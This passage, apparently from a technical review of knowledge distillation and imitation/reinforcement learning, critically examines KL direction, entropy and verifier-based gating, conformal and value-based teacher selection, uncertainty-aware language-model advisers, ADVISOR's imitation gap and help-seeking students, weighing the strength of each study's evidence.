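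The mathematics is right, but it probably doesn't explain the results. In training, the top 16 tokens held about 99.8% of the teacher's probability on average, which leaves little to distort. By the same argument, an EOPD student should also give the other tokens less probability than the teacher does, but the student gave them about 1.0%, compared with the teacher's 0.2%.

Ni and colleagues also compared the two targets in the same software, without a threshold. The Qwen3-1.7B student averaged 47.3% with ReTaCo's target, 43.4% with EOPD's and 46.1% with no forward term. Differences of four or five points may mean little in this study. When the weight of ReTaCo's forward term was changed, the average was 46.1% at a weight of 0, 41.9% at 0.5, 47.3% at 1 and 41.9% at 2. A real effect of the weight would be unlikely to fall, rise and fall again like this. Nearly half of the answers in three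 of the related ablations also hit the length limit, which could make scores vary widely between runs.

### How much the KL direction explains

Adding forward KL changes the student's entropy whether or not the teacher's uncertainty decides where to add it. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that a student trained to an optimum with forward KL has, on average,

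$$H(q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The proof works by multiplying all of the student's raw scores by a constant. At an optimum, a tiny change in scale can't lower the loss, so the student's average log-probability must be the same under its own distribution as under the teacher's. The student's entropy then equals its cross-entropy with the teacher, which is the right-hand side of the formula. It therefore exceeds the teacher's entropy by exactly the forward KL divergence, which measures how far the student is from matching the teacher. Minimizing reverse KL doesn't guarantee this relationship and usually lowers the student's entropy.

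They then separated the effect of KL direction from that of the text's source by distilling Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6B student with all four combinations of the two. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and on both kinds of text. Switching from the teacher's text to the student's own raised entropy slightly, by two to three times less than changing the KL direction did. They ran each combination once. The loss of high-entropy tokens that Jin and colleagues measured thus comes mainly from reverse KL, and forward KL would counteract it wherever it was applied.

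Higher entropy doesn't account for the whole gain in Pass@8, though. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the entropy bonus kept the student's entropy about as high as EOPD did, but produced only a little over half of EOPD's gain. Forward KL alone did no better on Pass@8 than reverse KL alone. The full gain seems to require that the student learn the teacher's particular alternatives as well as produce more varied output, with reverse KL to keep it accurate.

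In self-distillation, the direction of the KL divergence can matter more than the entropy weights. A teacher that sees the solution is more certain than the student, and because it is a copy of the student, it also loses entropy when the student does. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs on chemistry questions, reverse KL made the student's entropy collapse. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared directions with everything else fixed, and their student averaged 60.4% with forward KL, 61.6% with reverse KL and 68.2% with an equal blend of the two. These are also single runs, but the blend's lead over either direction is several times the 1.8 points that Li and colleagues gained from entropy weights.

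### Letting checked answers decide

Both entropy methods assume that the teacher's probabilities are a good guide once its uncertainty is accounted for. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested how well the teacher's preferences matched correctness at 19 points during an ordinary on-policy distillation run. At each point, the student generated eight answers to each of 150 problems. The researchers scored each answer by how much more likely its tokens were under the teacher than under the student, averaged over the answer.

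When one answer was right and the other wrong, the teacher's score favoured the wrong one in 39–51% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In another 347 pairs, where both answers were right or both wrong, Opus 4.8 judged which had the better reasoning, and the teacher's score agreed with it 56.8% of the time. The score therefore distinguished between answers almost everywhere, including in 84–98% of the groups that the verifier couldn't separate, but these distinctions were barely related to quality. However, the score compares the teacher with the student, and the two grow more alike during distillation, so it may be a poor measure of the teacher's absolute quality.

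This is a reason to rank answers by the verifier's mark first. UECR-GRPO adds the teacher's overall preference to that mark, but the preference is usually small. Across 22,811 pairs of right and wrong answers from another training run, adding it at the chosen strength never put a wrong answer above a right one. In effect, the teacher only ranks answers with the same mark.

Li and colleagues use the verifier to restrict the teacher to scoring wrong answers. After ten hours, this scored 3.3 points higher than blending the teacher's signal with GRPO on every answer. In the same table, entropy weights added 1.8 points. After one hour the blend was 0.7 points ahead, so the benefit of the restriction came later in training. Using the teacher only on right answers made the student worse. They attribute this to the teacher pushing one correct solution towards the wording of another, which teaches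 nothing about correctness. The comparison uses the same small test sets as the one for entropy weights, and they tried only one blend.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues apply the check to a whole problem at once. If any of the student's 16 answers is right, all 16 train with GRPO, and the teacher steps in only when every answer is wrong. Suppose one answer is right and 15 are wrong. Li and colleagues' rule would hand the 15 to the teacher, which removes the contrast that shows the student what worked. The problem-level rule keeps it. It also withdraws the teacher as the student improves. If each answer has a probability $s$ of being right, the teacher is used with probability

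$$(1-s)^{16},$$

which is 18.5% for $s=0.1$, 2.8% for $s=0.2$ and 0.3% for $s=0.3$. A constant teacher weight would go on pulling the student towards the teacher's biases even after the reward had become informative.

With this problem-level rule, the student averaged 70.3% on four science subjects, compared with 66.0% with Li and colleagues' rule and 65.7% with a teacher on every answer. Single runs are unreliable here too, since the physics score is 75.3% in the main results and 67.4% in an appendix for what should be the same setting. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared the two rules at five settings of a minor option (the number of tokens in the distillation loss), which gives five rough repeats of the comparison. The problem-level rule scored higher in all five, by 1.4 to 6.8 points and by 3.5 on average. This is better evidence than any of these trials offers for entropy weights.

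The lead of 13.6 points over GRPO is less meaningful. With the same base model and subjects, Li and colleagues' GRPO student reached 61.2% after one hour and 75.2% after ten, so the 56.7% in this comparison suggests that its GRPO training was short or badly tuned. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for GRPO than Li and colleagues did. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' training records also don't quite fit the rule. Early in the biology run, about 22% of groups had no correct answers, but about 35% of answers went to the teacher. As in SRPO, the test questions came from the subjects the student had trained on.

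Both rules check the student's answers but assume the teacher is competent. That assumption is reasonable when the teacher sees a correct solution, but not when an outside teacher faces unfamiliar problems. In that case, one could have the teacher attempt each problem several times and use its share of right answers as the weight. A teacher that confidently gets a problem wrong would then lose its influence, which an entropy gate cannot ensure. This requires extra computation and a known answer for every problem. A single weight per problem would also fail to reduce the influence of a teacher that can solve the problem from the start but gives bad advice after the student makes a mistake.

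## Experiments in imitation and reinforcement learning

A student that acts, such as a robot or a game-playing program, partly determines its own training data, because each choice affects which situation it faces next. If it copies an expert driver and makes a mistake on 1% of steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 37%, and the expert's driving rarely shows how to recover from one. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a standard bound on the reward lost through such mistakes, which can grow with the square of the number of steps.

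Because the student acts, it can also learn without the teacher, from the reward that follows each action it tries. A gate can then weight the teacher's term in the loss, as before, or select whose action the student carries out.

### Following the policy with the smaller set

Liu and colleagues tested their conformal gate in three gridworlds, small simulated maps made of square cells. In Lava 1, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Lava 2 is an altered version of Lava 1, and Door has walls and doorways. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, for at most 100 steps. Reaching the goal after $n$ steps gives a reward of $10-0.09n$, stepping into lava gives $-1$ and ends the attempt, and every other step subtracts 1% of the remaining distance.

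The teachers learned to imitate expert demonstrations in Lava 1 and Door. There were no demonstrations from Lava 2, so the agent's teacher there came from a different world. In every cell, both the teacher and the student get a conformal set of plausible actions. In the first version of the method, the agent takes the teacher's action if the teacher's set is smaller than its own, and otherwise takes its own. The later version chooses at random, giving the teacher's action a probability of

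$$\frac{e^{-u_T}}{e^{-u_T}+e^{-u_S}},$$

where $u_T$ and $u_S$ are the numbers of actions in the teacher's and student's sets. If the teacher's set has one action and the student's has three, the agent follows the teacher 88% of the time. The two rules performed about equally well.

With either rule, a schedule sets the probability that the agent skips the comparison at each step and follows its own policy. This probability rises during training.

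Liu and colleagues compared this with three baselines. SAC learns from the reward without a teacher. IBRL takes whichever action, the teacher's or the student's, has the higher estimated future reward. Soft IBRL adds some randomness to this choice. Over 1,000 episodes and ten random seeds, the conformal methods learned faster and reached higher rewards than the baselines in all three worlds. In Lava 2, their final reward was more than six times the best baseline's, while IBRL ended up doing about as poorly as the teacher.

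The ten seeds and the baseline without a teacher make this a better test than many. But Liu and colleagues show the rewards only as curves, and a sixfold gain is hard to interpret when rewards can be negative. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns about 8, so a method that reached it in one run out of six would average roughly a sixth of what a reliable method earned. The gain could therefore come from more runs reaching the goal rather than from the agent finding a much better route.

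The schedule that gradually hands control to the student is a bigger complication, because with a poor teacher it is a good idea whether or not anyone measures uncertainty. IBRL, as described, has no such schedule. The missing comparison is with an agent that uses the same schedule but otherwise always takes the teacher's action.

### What a small set means for an acting teacher

For images, Liu and colleagues calibrated the teacher on true labels. In the gridworlds, they let the teacher act in the new world and calibrated it on the actions it took. The conformal guarantee is then that the set usually contains the action the teacher would take, which may not be a good one. A teacher that walks into lava with 99% probability would have a set containing only that action, and under the first version of the rule, the student would follow the teacher until its own set was equally small.

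The altered lava world is an especially hard case for this gate. Liu and colleagues describe the agent's state as its coordinates on the map. A teacher that receives only coordinates gives the same probabilities in a given cell wherever the lava is, so moving the lava cannot make it less certain there. Its sets can still change a little, because calibration in the new world changes the cutoff. The missing factor in Hara and Hino's analysis poses the same problem, since it never enters the teacher's outputs. The teacher might be uncertain in cells that the demonstrations rarely visited, but that uncertainty is unrelated to where the new lava is.

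The method probably succeeded in Lava 2 because the student could learn about the lava from the reward and increasingly controlled its own actions. The result is still useful because it shows that a student can get a head start from a poor teacher and then outgrow it, but it is weak evidence that the conformal sets identified the teacher's mistakes.

### Choosing by estimated value

Unlike choosing by uncertainty, choosing by value can correct the agent's course when the teacher is confidently wrong. Once the agent has followed the teacher into lava a few times, the estimated value of that action should fall, however certain the teacher is. But the estimates come from experience, so they are poor at first. An untrained estimator may rank a good action from the teacher below a random one from the student, which is how Liu and colleagues explain IBRL's slower learning.

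That doesn't explain why IBRL stayed near the teacher's level in Lava 2 after the estimator had been learning for hundreds of episodes. Liu and colleagues say this happened because IBRL ignores uncertainty. Too little exploration could also be the cause, because an agent that rarely tries its own actions may never discover that they are better. If so, adding the schedule to IBRL might remove much of the difference.

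AdapMen, the method of Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses value differently. It lets an expert take over when the expert's action is worth more than the student's by some threshold $p$, assuming the expert would handle the rest of the task. Mistakes that cost less than $p$ go uncorrected. If the rewards at each of $H$ steps lie between 0 and 1, the student's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

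$$pH+\delta\,\varepsilon H^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate on the steps it trains on, and $\delta$ is the share of steps on which the expert takes over. Take 100 steps and an error rate of 1%. If the expert is always in control ($p=0$, $\delta=1$), the bound is 100, which is the most anyone could lose and so guarantees nothing. If a threshold of 0.05 leaves the expert in control on 10% of steps, the bound is $5+10=15$. Less help from the expert can therefore give a better guarantee, provided that the help comes where mistakes are costly.

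An uncertainty gate ignores how much a wrong choice matters. A teacher may be very uncertain which of two equally good routes to take, but only slightly uncertain at the edge of a cliff, where the choice matters a great deal. But AdapMen's rule needs an estimate of the expert's value function, and it takes the expert as the standard for good behaviour, so it wouldn't protect a student from a bad expert.

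### Language-model advisers

Two studies compare an uncertainty gate with a fixed decay of guidance. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, trained an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a gridworld. Its adviser was BERT, a small early language model that they had fine-tuned on 21,500 situations from this same task. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy $H$ of its average prediction under dropout. The agent then drew its action from

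$$(1-H)\,P_{\text{adviser}}+H\,P_{\text{student}}.$$

In the alternative, the adviser's weight fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over training.

In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with a more accurate adviser, which they had fine-tuned on an 8×4 grid. They trained agents on 4×4 and 8×8 grids. The table's first results column gives the total reward over training in the 2024 experiment, measured as the area under the reward curve. The other two give the percentage of training episodes in which the 2026 agents reached the goal.

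| Guidance | Total reward | Success, 4×4 | Success, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 938 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear decay | 2,978 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| Adviser without dropout | 4,240 | 94.0 | 72.3 |
| Adviser with dropout, weighted by entropy | 4,319 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The entropy gate beat linear decay by a wide margin each time, but these scores come from training episodes in which the adviser could still act. The gated student kept its adviser until the end, while the student with linear decay lost it. In the 2024 experiment, reward under linear decay fell as the adviser withdrew, so that student had evidently not learned to manage alone. The gated student may not have learned to either. Neither paper reports testing both students without the adviser, which would have settled this.

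Neither paper reports how well the adviser did alone. Bhatta and colleagues' adviser chose the same action as a route planner in 99.17% of situations. At that accuracy, it would complete a typical seven-step route without a mistake about 94% of the time, and it could recover from many mistakes within the 50-step limit. The gated agent could therefore have reached its 99.9% success rate even if the student had learned nothing.

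The result for linear decay on the 8×8 grid is also hard to believe. The agent reached the goal once in 1,000 episodes, although the adviser's weight would have averaged about 95% over the first 100. The same adviser led to 997 successes with the entropy gate, so the agent with linear decay should have had dozens of early ones. Its scores look like those of an agent with no adviser, and Bhatta and colleagues describe the run as linear decay in one place and as "PPO alone" in another (PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used).

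Both studies used a single random seed, and dropout added only 2% to the total reward in the 2024 experiment. The evidence that entropy identified bad advice is also weak. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report that 80% of wrong suggestions had an entropy above half the maximum, but not how many right ones did. Bhatta and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.20 for an adviser that was right 99% of the time. An adviser that accurate can hardly be overconfident, so its average confidence must have been only about 80%. The gate therefore gave the student more control than the adviser's accuracy justified.

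Letting a teacher act also causes a problem for PPO, which assumes that the student learns from actions its own policy chose. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) limits the influence of steps on which the teacher intervened if the student's current policy would be unlikely to take the same action. The weight given to these steps does not depend on the teacher's uncertainty.

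### The imitation gap

A teacher can be certain and correct but still be a bad example for the student if it sees something the student can't. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and proposed an early remedy called ADVISOR. The "imitation gap" is their term for the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's best imitation of it.

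In the main example, an agent faces four doors. The first opens only with a long code, which never changes, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. The student can't tell these three doors apart, so the best it can do by imitation is to choose one at random, for an average reward of −0.67. It would do better to learn the code, but the teacher never uses it.

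The same thing happens whenever several situations look alike to the student. Weihs and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator's policy averages the teacher's policy across those situations. An entropy gate would not help, because the teacher's entropy is zero in each one. Language-model teachers that see a reference solution can create the same problem.

ADVISOR measures the gap with a second copy of the student's policy, trained only by imitation. Where the copy matches the teacher well, the student imitates. Where it doesn't, the student learns from the reward:

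$$L=w\,L_{\text{imitation}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{reward}},\qquad w=\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{copy})\big).$$

At the doors, the copy gives the teacher's choice a probability of one third. With $\alpha=2$, the weight on imitation is 0.11 there, and it rises to 0.90 in a situation where the copy gives the teacher's action a probability of 95%. The comparison uses a copy because the student also learns from the reward and may have good reasons to depart from the teacher.

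Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen simulated tasks, mostly navigation. For nine of them, they trained 50 versions of each method with random settings and reported the best result one could expect from trying ten. This gives the baselines as much tuning as the new method. The baselines also include a constant blend of imitation and reward, which many of the experiments described earlier lack. These are some of the average rewards, where 1 is the maximum for the lava and wall tasks and the best a student can expect from the doors:

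| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Both, without ADVISOR | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| Crossing lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Crossing lava, corrupted teacher | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Crossing walls, corrupted teacher | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

With a normal teacher, ADVISOR was barely better at crossing lava than other combinations of imitation and reward. Its large gains came where imitation failed in part of the task. On two further lava tasks, it scored 0.77 and 0.80, while no other approach scored above 0.04. Weihs and colleagues designed some of these tasks to contain an imitation gap, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence of how often such gaps occur.

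The tests in realistic 3D buildings are more informative about ordinary use. When the task was to reach a given position, ADVISOR's agent succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 78.2% for a constant blend. When the task was to find a type of object, the teacher sped up learning but did not raise the final success rate. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR's agent succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the constant blend, but by the end the agent trained on reward alone was slightly better, at 31.6% against ADVISOR's 29.9%.

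The corrupted teachers gave random actions near the goal. ADVISOR handles this well because a policy trained to copy the teacher can't learn to predict random actions, so the weight on imitation falls. But a teacher that always made the same mistake would be easy to copy, and the weight would stay high. RAVEN and the conformal sets in the gridworlds can also treat consistency as a sign of quality.

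Another of the thirteen tasks shows that a better-informed teacher can be worse for the student. The agent had to find a goal while seeing only a few cells around it. Students that imitated a teacher with the same range of vision did nearly as well as possible for that range. Students did much worse when their teacher could see even slightly farther.

*RAIL* (2026) changes the teacher instead of the weight. It learns a shared representation of what the teacher and the student each observe, then trains the teacher by reinforcement learning to act only on that representation, so the teacher can use only information the student could recover. RAIL requires access to the teacher's training, whereas ADVISOR works with a fixed teacher.

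### Teachers with several right answers

Ambiguity also causes trouble for a student that acts. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) considers a student that decides when to ask for help. A common rule is to ask when uncertain. Suppose one teacher always goes right at a crossing, another always goes down, and both routes are equally good. A student that has learned perfectly from both gives each action a probability of one half, so it looks uncertain and keeps asking even though it has nothing left to learn.

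The paper separates this spread into variation within each teacher and disagreement between teachers. The formula is the same as for an ensemble, but disagreement between teachers doesn't imply that one of them is wrong, as it does when copies of one model disagree about a fact. Two teachers can prefer different routes and both be right, so a gate that treats disagreement as ignorance would discount good advice.

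The student's own ignorance is a third quantity, and estimating it here requires many samples. When the teachers disagreed, an estimate from a few samples rose during training, although the student was learning. It took about 50 samples for the estimate to fall as it should.

Under the proposed alternative, APIL, the student asks for help when it predicts that it will make little progress towards the goal, regardless of uncertainty. The table compares APIL with other rules on a task in which an agent follows written directions through photographed buildings. The fixed teacher always recommended the same action in a given situation, and the varying teacher chose at random among the acceptable actions. All figures are percentages.

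| When the student asks | Success, fixed teacher | Success, varying teacher | Steps with a question, fixed | Steps with a question, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 35.2 | 35.1 | 100 | 100 |
| When uncertain | 29.6 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 39.0 |
| When it predicts an error | 34.2 | 34.9 | 29.0 | 31.1 |
| When it predicts little progress | 35.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

With the varying teacher, the uncertain student asked on 12 percentage points more of its steps and hardly improved. APIL did about as well as a student that asked at every step, with fewer than a third of the questions. But APIL had extra information, because the teacher told it the distance to the goal whenever it asked and at the end of each attempt. A student that predicted its own errors without using those distances did almost as well.

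Teachers can also change their behaviour during training. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) therefore updates its conformal calibration as new labels arrive, even when the expert labels only some of the steps. This keeps the calibration matched to the expert's current behaviour, whether that behaviour has improved or worsened.

None of these experiments uses demonstrators of clearly unequal skill. If one person reached the goal in eight steps and another in twelve, both might act with complete certainty, and their disagreement would look the same as a harmless difference in preference. A gate would need some measure of success, such as the reward or the distance to the goal, to select the better demonstrator.
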